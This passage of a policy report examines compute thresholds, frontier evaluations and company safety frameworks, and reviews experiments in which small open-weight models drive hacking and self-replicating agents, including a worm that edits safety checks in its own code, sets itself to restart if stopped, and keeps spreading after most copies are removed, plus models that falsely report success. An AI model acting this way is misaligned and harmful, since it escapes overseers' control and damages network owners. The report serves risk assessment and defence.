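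Anthropic proposes a lower threshold. McCandlish says the company described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models since June 2026. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so the change would probably burden it more than them. That makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate someone else, although Anthropic also advertises its efficiency by saying so.

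### Would a lower line reach low-compute agents?

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would fix the problem McCandlish describes, at least for now, but it still wouldn't cover low-compute agents. The table shows how far a legislature would have to lower the threshold to cover them, using the A100 at full speed and the two example models from the discussion of the compute formula, which have 30 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.

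| Line (FLOP) | Time on one A100 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 10,000 years | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,000 years | The 30-billion-parameter example (2.7 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁴ | about 100 years | The 3.8-billion-parameter example (7.5 × 10²²) |
| 10²³ | about 10 years | The same 3.8-billion-parameter example |

A university department could pass 10²³ in a little over five weeks with a hundred such chips, so a line set there would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed even 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The forecast predates McCandlish's disclosure, and if developers keep getting more from each operation, the count may be lower even though the models are just as capable. Each tenfold cut in the line would bring in many more developers, most of whose models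 are harmless, but no line above zero would cover a heuristic agent, which needs no training.

A lower compute threshold would also put its duties on the wrong party. The trainer of a small open-weight model is often a company or university with no connection to whoever later puts the model in a harness and uses it in an attack. Tests before release could still help, since a developer who found a serious danger could withhold the weights. But even under a new rule, developers could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

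A regulator might instead try to limit access to the computation that agents use while running. Puri tested this idea in January 2026, first tracing the tenfold shrinkage of open models. Puri took all the models that had reached a given average score by a given date and recorded their 25th-percentile size. That size fell at all five scores examined, which were between 30 and 50 per cent, and also when Puri used each of the six tests separately. Meta's Llama models improved at every size and converged towards a score of about 45 per cent, so the advantage of the larger ones narrowed.

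Puri then asked how much computation it would take to run campaigns of digital harm with models under 30 billion parameters. The campaigns covered disinformation, targeted scam emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes (including sexual extortion), and Puri based each on a historical case to keep its scale realistic. These cases included the network of automated accounts that spread disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign into tasks such as writing a post, generating an image or producing seconds of speech, and measured what each task required on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. Since nobody knows exactly which model or image resolution an attacker would choose, Puri repeated the calculation many times with different values and reported the range.

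Either a single V100 or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop computer could cover most of that range, and the United States restricted the export of neither. Ten V100s provided more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign. Puri found that such a cluster cost thousands of dollars second-hand. Even running for a year at their peak rate of 125 trillion operations a second each, ten V100s would perform only about 4 × 10²² operations, fewer than were used to train the smallest model in the table.

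Puri also measured the computation needed for five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer-service calls, detecting spam, and training a recommendation system. Restrictions on hardware depend on harmful uses needing more computation than legitimate ones, but all five ordinary uses needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop all five.

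The study measures the cost of running the models and assumes that they would do the job well enough to deceive people. Puri calls this assumption "not totally proven" for models under 30 billion parameters, but likely to become true soon if it is not already. The supporting evidence is strongest for persuasion and imitation. In one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people spotted synthetic faces or voices only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of this evidence involves an agent that must plan over many steps and recover from its mistakes. The simulation also covers only the generation of text, images and sound, although a campaign would need accounts, target lists and a way to collect the money as well.

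The choice of harms matters even more, because the thresholds exist for harm on a much larger scale than fraud and sexual extortion, which ruin lives but are crimes that police already pursue. Puri's results show that thresholds cannot prevent common digital crime, but not whether a small model could do anything worse. If some worse harm required more computation than ordinary business does, a limit on hardware might still prevent it.

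Governments can also set a lower threshold for one kind of model. The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A narrow threshold like this covers small specialised models without burdening every chatbot. However, whoever sets it must know in advance which training data make a small model dangerous, and it does not cover an agent that only uses such a model as a tool.

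### Thresholds on companies

Another way to keep up with better algorithms is to regulate the company rather than each model. California does this in part, because it uses a revenue test to determine which frontier developers must publish a safety framework. A proposed ballot measure in the state would go further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal impact estimate report* (2026), it would create a state commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and by substantial AI research in California.

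A company threshold is clearly the better tool for the problem that McCandlish disclosed. Everything a large developer builds would fall under the same rules, including models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, models used only internally, and the harnesses in which it runs them. The company would keep its duties even if it found a better training method. The regulator also would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, which is difficult when developers repeatedly retrain and distil the same model.

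Which companies a size threshold covers depends on how it measures size. Revenue lags behind a company's ability to build powerful models, so a start-up with billions in investment but no product yet would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold in the year it trained its first powerful model. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover that company. Neither measure covers a small firm that adapts an open-weight model, and the person most likely to build a harmful low-compute agent may not have a company.

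The California review recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would remove the size test. The standards would cover the small developer of an open-weight model, but would also impose some duties on thousands of firms that pose no unusual danger. They would still not cover an anonymous programmer who downloads the model, writes a harness and runs it on a home computer, because they apply to those who develop AI as a business and can be found.

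*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report from June 2025, proposed combining several measures. According to Mondaq's summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a threshold could weigh a model's test performance, number of commercial users and level of risk, and regulators could revise it as the technology changes. Heim and Koessler also suggest pairing compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. Counting users suits chatbots, whose potential for harm grows with their audience, but a self-spreading worm needs only one user, and its author has no reason to report any figure to a regulator.

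## Would frontier evaluations and company safety frameworks catch the danger?

A frontier evaluation measures what a model can do, whatever its training compute, so it could catch a dangerous model that falls far below every compute threshold. But evaluators must choose which models to test, which threats to consider and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities, and they can miss a low-compute agent at each of these steps.

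### A frontier evaluation, step by step

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous outsiders could make it. Their study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is a more thorough test than most models receive.

Evaluations usually test a company's newest and most capable model. Before OpenAI released two models, Wallace and colleagues tested the larger one, reasonably assuming that the 20-billion-parameter version was less capable. But the smaller model is easier to run at home, and a test before release cannot cover the harnesses that people write for either model a year later.

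Evaluators then decide who might use the model to do what. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. In biology, they asked how close the model came to OpenAI's "High" level, at which it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, they expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. In both scenarios a person directs the model towards a goal, so evaluators could miss an agent that spreads between machines by itself at this step.

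The third step is to choose a harness and carry out elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a web browser. They also tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next actions, but none added more than four percentage points.

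Wallace and colleagues used a harness that was much less ambitious than their training. They acknowledge that it was basic and that other researchers had obtained better results with harnesses that track progress and delegate tasks. Most of the failures they saw had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made errors in its tool calls and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Harnesses such as Mingbird are designed to reduce such failures, so a better harness might have helped where further training did not.

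The fourth step is to decide which score counts as dangerous. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. They thought someone searching published code for flaws could feasibly make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

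A low success rate is less reassuring when an agent can choose its victims. Suppose an agent fails against 95 per cent of the machines it attacks. It would be of little use to a spy who needs one particular machine, but a worm with the same failure rate that reaches 10,000 machines would still take control of 500.

Scores can also overstate danger, especially in biology. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how wide the gap between such scores and real harm can be. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had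 only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the work.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI also considered that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. OpenAI could not reverse its decision once people had downloaded the weights. If a stranger builds an agent from an old model, nobody has to submit the agent for evaluation, so no such decision is required.

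### What tests of smaller models found

Few home computers could run gpt-oss-120b well, but Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including three with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its first hacking test used the 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges in CyBench, a public benchmark. Each model had a Linux machine with hacking tools, a plain ReAct harness and one run of up to 30 messages per challenge. The second test, PACEbench, was more realistic, with real software flaws, networks that mixed vulnerable and secure machines, and firewalls. Each model had up to five attempts of 150 steps.

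The table shows results for some of the models, along with those from a third test, in which agents could copy themselves.

| Model | CyBench puzzles solved | PACEbench score | Runs in which it copied itself | Runs with more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8b | 5% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32b | 17.5% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
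| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 41.7% | 100% | 0% |

Shanghai AI Lab set its early-warning thresholds at 40 per cent on CyBench and 50 per cent on PACEbench. No model reached either threshold or completed an attack through a chain of linked machines. These results are good evidence that the small models of mid-2025 were poor at hacking in a plain harness. Weak models often used up their messages while still exploring, so a higher message limit might have helped them. But 83 of the 90 solutions on CyBench came with the first answer submitted, which suggests that the models rarely recovered from a mistake. The lab also cautions that its test networks were much simpler than real ones and that it did not test malware writing or advanced social engineering.

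Small open models have improved since then, but the laboratory's next round of tests would not have shown by how much. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) more than doubled the number of PACEbench environments and added a harder test of self-copying. It also replaced the models with newer ones, the smallest of which has 27 billion parameters.

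A model that is poor at hacking can still copy itself more than its task requires. In the 2025 test of self-copying, each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of linked computers and had to keep its response times acceptable as requests increased. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agent had a manual for the cluster and permission to start new programs. Qwen3-8b started a working copy of itself in eight of ten runs, and in five of those it made more copies than the task required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied itself in every run, but never more than necessary. The laboratory found no simple relationship between capability and risk in this test, and the riskiest models were of middling capability.

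Starting more copies is a normal way to handle a heavy load on such a cluster, so the test shows poor restraint rather than an ability to escape. Restraint also depended on the instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 90 per cent of runs, but in only 20 per cent when the researchers told it not to consume the cluster's resources.

*RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether a model could spread without permission. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines while evading human control. The institute tested seven frontier models in simulated environments on 20 families of tasks. With ten attempts per task, the best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 families, and in 9 when tested only on the hardest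 versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and handle cryptocurrency, but they failed to fool identity checks with forged documents. They also struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves and to steal weights protected by realistic security.

The institute reasons that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. A model might do every task separately and still fail to combine them, so the institute does not claim that success on all the tasks would show that a model can replicate. The scores may also be too low, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported success without having done anything.

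The institute's reasoning applies well to a frontier model that would have to leave its developer's servers, but it is much weaker for a low-compute agent. An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. If it runs on hijacked computers, it needs neither money nor an identity document. Two of the three obstacles that stopped the frontier models would then disappear. The third, a lasting installation, might also be easier, because the agent's author could write the installation program in advance. Guan and colleagues' worm, built on an open-weight model from 2025, gives a more direct reason to doubt the reassuring test results.

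### Does a harness change how safely a model behaves?

Evaluators test behaviour as well as ability, often by describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. In their example questionnaire, evaluators tell a model in a few sentences that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to infer this from a jumble of emails, chat messages and files, and could take many actions the questionnaire doesn't mention. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

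A large experiment supports part of their argument. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put standard safety questions to six leading models, directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, flattery, falsehoods and needless refusals. Two harnesses, ReAct and one in which a second copy of the model criticises each answer, lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third harness splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the replies. It lowered the average share by 7.3 points.

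Much of that drop may come from how the test works. When the third harness split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model was answering a different kind of question. In a separate comparison, Gringras found that changing only the format and its accompanying scoring method could shift a safety score by about 5 to 20 points.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On the questions about flattery, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators should test each combination of model and harness. A company that sells one product can do that, but nobody can do it for a popular open-weight model, because anyone can write a new harness.

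The experiment is only indirect evidence about catastrophic harm. Gringras did not test dangerous abilities, and the ReAct harness had only a calculator, a text search and a notepad. The results show that test conditions can change a safety score, but not that a harness makes a small model dangerous.

### What the companies have promised

Safety frameworks are supposed to turn test results into action. Anthropic wrote one of the first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work,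 and risk reports with provisions for external review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still works through capability levels. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead places autonomous replication among the "research categories", which could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI says it is developing threat models and tests for these. In a May 2026 document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) confirms that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

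*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, describes another provider that lists autonomous replication among its main risks, alongside hacking, AI research and biological weapons. That provider scored zero on searching for unknown risks because its policy had no procedure for finding dangers not already on its list. A low-compute agent that does harm in an unexpected way would be such a danger.

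All these frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, are a company's promises about its own models. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by testing what outsiders might turn it into. But a company cannot promise safeguards for an agent that an outsider builds from a competitor's old model, and no company has made a promise about heuristic agents that contain no model.

### The frontier as an early warning

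Defenders of frontier evaluations can reply that nobody needs to test every small model, because new abilities appear in the largest models first. If a frontier model can break into a company's network, everyone learns that small open models may later be able to do the same, and has time to prepare. Wallace and colleagues likewise predict that even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

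The warning's value depends on how much time it gives. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, which is roughly the delay to expect for large open-weight models, since the best of these are Chinese. Individual results suggest similar or shorter delays. The retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests less than four months after o3's release. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which ended in July 2025, Qwen3-32b solved as many CyBench puzzles as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a delay of under eight months. But each model solved only seven puzzles, and GPT-4o was not the strongest model of its time.

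Puri's data allow a rough estimate for smaller hardware. If the model size needed for a given test score falls tenfold each year, the delay in years between a large model and a small one with the same score is

t = log₁₀(N_large / N_small)

where N is the number of parameters. An ability that first appears in an open model with 300 billion parameters would reach one with 30 billion after a year. Starting from 1,000 billion parameters, it would take log₁₀(33), or about a year and a half. Adding the six or seven months between the frontier and large open models gives a total of one and a half to two years. The Qwen3-32b result suggests that the delay can be much shorter. It could also be longer for open-ended work, which standard tests measure poorly and where Hu and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from elaborate harnesses.

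In cybersecurity, the warning has already come. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence in August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the level above "High". If models that run on a single GPU lag the frontier by eight months to two years, they could have comparable abilities between spring 2027 and summer 2028. This crude extrapolation gives software makers and network owners a rough idea of how long they have to prepare.

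The simplest way the warning could still fail is that evaluators use too weak a harness. If they test a frontier model in a basic harness and find nothing alarming, they may conclude that small models will be safe for years. Someone could then write a better harness and get the dangerous result from a much smaller model. To make the warning reliable, evaluators would have to test frontier models in the best harnesses available and repeat the tests as harnesses improve.

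Some dangers also arise because a model is small. A model that needs a rack of specialised servers cannot copy itself onto an ordinary office computer, so testing it reveals little about how far a model that can run on such a computer could spread. Tests of frontier models also don't show how much restraint small models will have. In Shanghai AI Lab's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only the copies it needed, while the much weaker Qwen3-8b often made too many. Tests of language models give no warning of heuristic agents, which may depend on a newly discovered software flaw rather than an advance in AI.

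An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. When a frontier model reaches a dangerous level of capability, its developer can restrict access to it or block dangerous requests. Neither measure affects the open-weight model that acquires the same ability a year later, and Wallace and colleagues showed that further training can remove such a model's refusals almost completely. Most of the useful preparation is up to others, such as software makers, who can repair flaws, and DNA suppliers, who can check orders for dangerous sequences. They have made no commitment under any company's framework. CSIS reports that the US government published a framework for DNA screening in 2023 and was due to update it by August 2025. The update was still unfinished a year after that deadline.

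## What have experiments with small-model agents shown?

Shanghai AI Lab found the small models of mid-2025 poor at hacking, but it tested them in a plain harness and gave each only a few attempts. In their worm study, released in June 2026, Guan and colleagues instead focused on the harness, left a small model unchanged, and let the agent keep trying on a whole network for a week.

### The worm and its network

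The worm runs on an open-weight language model from 2025, compressed to fit on one Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. Guan and colleagues have not named the model, to avoid helping others build a similar worm, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute. The model may also be too large to meet Puri's definition of a low-compute model, which stops at 30 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, 80 GB could hold almost 160 billion parameters.

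The target network consisted of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers. They included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and simple devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness common in company networks, either a documented software flaw or a set-up mistake such as a default password. The worm had no advance information about these weaknesses. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started a single copy of the worm on a separate machine and let it run for seven days.

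Because the worm could rewrite its own code, its logs might have been wrong. The researchers therefore also inspected the machines directly and counted a success only when the inspection matched the logs.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but they were 70 per cent of the network and 73.8 per cent of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The copies made further copies, for about five generations in a typical run and seven in the longest.

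Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The harness found the published advisories and passed them to the model, and the worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, the retrieved document already explained how to exploit them, so the result shows that a small model can follow new instructions but not that it can discover flaws itself. This is still a significant change from WannaCry, which used fixed methods. WannaCry struck months after a patch for its main flaw became available, when many owners had still not installed it. A worm that can read advisories could reach such owners much sooner.

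### Information or judgement?

Guan and colleagues suggest that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they contain less technical knowledge, not because they make worse decisions, and that a harness can close much of the gap with larger models.

Their harness looks up missing facts and keeps notes outside the model, so a fact found early is still available many steps later. It calls the model separately to make a plan, compare the plan with earlier failures, choose an action and summarise the result. Ordinary code checks that each stage is complete before the next begins, and makes the agent change its approach after repeated failures.

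The pattern of errors partly supports the hypothesis. The worm identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of its attempts. It did about as well on set-up mistakes as on documented flaws, although no catalogue lists the set-up mistakes on each machine. In about two thirds of the cases where it identified a weakness but failed to exploit it, the model had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in the code.

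But retrieved documents do not supply the skill of writing correct code, and the model consistently made errors when it had to install the worm on a new machine. The researchers therefore added finished code to the harness for the routine parts of the job and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, it installed a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled. All the reported runs used the full harness, so they do not show how much each part contributed, or whether a larger model would have gained as much from the harness.

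The results also cast doubt on the reassuring evaluations of open-weight models, including OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, though the tasks differed. OpenAI's hardest puzzles required professional skill, while the worm relied on common weaknesses and needed only a way to recognise them.

### Why some machines held out

According to the paper, the worm gained administrator control in 44 per cent of its attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of succeeding within four attempts would be 1 − 0.56⁴, or 90 per cent. Four attempts on every machine would then have captured about 30 of the 33, but the worm captured an average of 23.1.

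The results for individual machines explain the shortfall. The worm compromised one machine at the first attempt in all 15 runs. It made 64 attempts on a second machine across those runs and succeeded in only four of them. It compromised two more machines once each, after 49 and 54 attempts. Fifteen machines were compromised in at least 13 runs and seven in five or fewer, though a set-up fault was the main reason for one of those low counts. The model had particular trouble with Windows commands and with unfamiliar web applications, where it invented pages that did not exist. Later copies of the worm ran on the same model and tended to fail in the same places.

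Because of these resistant machines, the worm's overall success rate is lower than the 44 per cent figure. The counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent. Averaging the 33 machines' separate rates gives about 45 per cent, because a machine compromised on the first attempt then counts as much as one attacked fifty times. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, multiplies the success rates for identifying a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy to get about 37 per cent for a complete attack.

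### What made the worm's task easier

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Every machine was vulnerable, so the worm never had to search for a weak target among secure ones. The network had no antivirus program, intrusion detection or active firewall. It was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues describe as the worst case for a defender. The set-up fault, however, made the attack harder, because it left one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs.

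The main runs also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computation. The worm is designed to capture machines with GPUs and install the model on them, so that its copies on ordinary machines can send requests to those machines. But the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the target network. Each run could make about ten requests at a time from the start.

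The researchers tested model hosting separately on the network's five GPU machines, giving the agent administrator access in advance. The agent set up the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying the worm without the model succeeded in 30 of 32. All the parts of a self-sustaining worm therefore worked, but no run showed a worm growing entirely on computing power it had captured.

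The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of captured machines grew roughly linearly at first, whereas a conventional worm with plenty of targets spreads faster as its copies multiply. The fixed pool of GPUs may have contributed to the linear growth. A worm starting from a single GPU would probably have been even slower.

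The worm left traces that network monitoring could detect. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, but a criminal would have no reason to leave that out.

Some of the worm's behaviour surprised the researchers. On several occasions, it edited safety checks in its own code, including a list of machines it was not allowed to attack. It remained confined because the barriers that contained it ran outside the machines it could control. In two runs, it set up a copy of itself to restart automatically if someone stopped it, although it had not been instructed to do this.

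In another run, which the researchers excluded from the results, they had accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies shared the passwords and spread quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and it spread through the network again. Because of the passwords, this run is a poor guide to how fast the worm normally spreads, but it shows that removing almost every copy may not be enough to stop it.

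### Models that install copies of themselves

A month before the worm study, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into another machine and install everything it needs to run there, including the model (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They identified the models they used and ran them in general-purpose harnesses without adapting the harnesses to the task.

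The agent received the address of a target running a web application with one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The application also stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Parameters | Runs | Working copies |
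|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 36 | 29 (81%) |

The first three models ran on a single A100, and the fourth needed two newer data-centre chips. The last two are commercial models whose weights the agent could not access, so it installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The results for these two models therefore measure skill at the task, not an ability to copy themselves.

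Refusals greatly affect some of these rates. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7 and 15 per cent, while Qwen3.6-27B's falls only to 27 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense for open-weight models, since an attacker can reword the request or train the model not to refuse.

With so few runs, the 27-billion-parameter model may have outperformed the larger one by chance. The smaller model was also newer and ran in a different harness. Its result still matters for compute thresholds because a model of that size would normally fall below even the European threshold.

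For most models in this study, breaking in was easier than installing a copy. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. For the worm, breaking in was harder, because its developers had automated much of the copying. Where an agent fails therefore depends partly on which steps programmers have already automated. Air and colleagues expect better harnesses to raise success at both stages.

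They also tested whether a copy could continue the attack. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different flaw, and at each step the model started a copy that attacked the next machine. The researchers had set up all the targets and made sure each copy could find the next target.

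This chain is a single demonstration, and the 122-billion-parameter model's results suggest that such chains usually fail before the end. The model's success rate was 19 per cent on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. With only one attempt at each step, it would complete all three in about one run in a thousand. Retries would make the odds much better, and the worm study shows how much repeated attempts can help.

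### Copying without breaking in

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with between 1.7 and 123 billion parameters. They told each agent to copy itself and gave it the credentials for the target, an isolated environment on the same server, so it did not have to attack the target. The agent had to request access, move its files, install missing software and start a working copy. Each model had ten trials.

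Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The largest, with 123 billion parameters, succeeded in seven trials, as did Qwen2.5-32B, which is about a quarter of its size. The smallest to succeed had 14 billion parameters. The paper's detailed results list three successes in ten trials for that model, but its introduction gives a rate of 10 per cent for a model of that size. Success rose with general ability, and no model below a certain score on a standard test succeeded.

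Pan and colleagues also describe a trial in which a 72-billion-parameter model copied itself without being explicitly told to. The agent had read that an upgrade would shut it down permanently, and its task was to keep the system running throughout. Copying itself was a fairly natural way to carry out that task, so the trial is weak evidence that models replicate on their own initiative.

A more recent study, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), suggests a similar lower limit on size for a different task. Researchers asked models to write a small program, containing its own tiny neural network, that could reproduce. Five leading models and two open-weight ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters wrote programs whose offspring also reproduced. None of the 18 models the researchers ran on local hardware did so. Those models had at most 30 billion parameters, but the researchers had also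 compressed them, so size may not be the only cause.

### Could such an agent run on household devices?

An agent that needs an 80 GB data-centre chip can install its model on only a small share of the world's computers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with much cheaper hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a 9-billion-parameter model set up a working model server on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from a hobbyist's board to data-centre processors. Setting up a model server was one of the steps that stopped many agents in the Palisade study.

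In Anthropic's test on a network of eight simulated Android devices, deliberately left open, only GLM-5.2 could complete the full sequence without help, spreading from one device to the next and setting up a model on each. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, but the model it installed on them had 8 billion parameters. Every smaller open-weight model in the test failed unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The results therefore do not show a small model spreading by itself across household devices.

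Speed is another obstacle. Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and got 0.39 tokens per second in total. At that speed, attacking one machine would take about four and a half days if it required 300 calls to the model with 500 tokens of output each. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) also reports that such a worm would take days to copy itself. It adds that small models may be only months away from spreading this way, though Anthropic's researchers describe their estimates of how far and how fast they would spread as rough.

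### What the experiments leave open

Agents built on models that fit on one data-centre GPU can now find common security weaknesses, exploit many of them and set up working copies of themselves, if the targets are weak and nobody interferes. The evidence is strongest for models with about 27 billion parameters or more. Agents built on smaller models have copied themselves only when researchers gave them access to the target.

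None of the experiments included a defender. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and argues that sending 100 GB to every new victim would attract attention. The point about transfer size is a good objection to the 122-billion-parameter model, which takes up 119 GB. It is weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits in about 14 GB when compressed to half a byte per parameter. It hardly applies to most copies of the worm, which leave the model on another machine.

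The studies also didn't compare their agents with a heuristic agent. Attack programs already existed for flaws in many of the worm's targets, and a conventional worm carrying a large collection of these programs might have captured some of the same machines much faster. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the danger comes from the language model. No study tested whether agents could do serious damage after a break-in, such as disabling a hospital or a power station. Researchers had also given the agents the goal of spreading. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, several experts said they worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents spreading by themselves.

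A worm keeps growing only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines, meaning ones that are both vulnerable and able to run the model. If only one machine in a thousand were suitable, each copy would have to examine over 3,000. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

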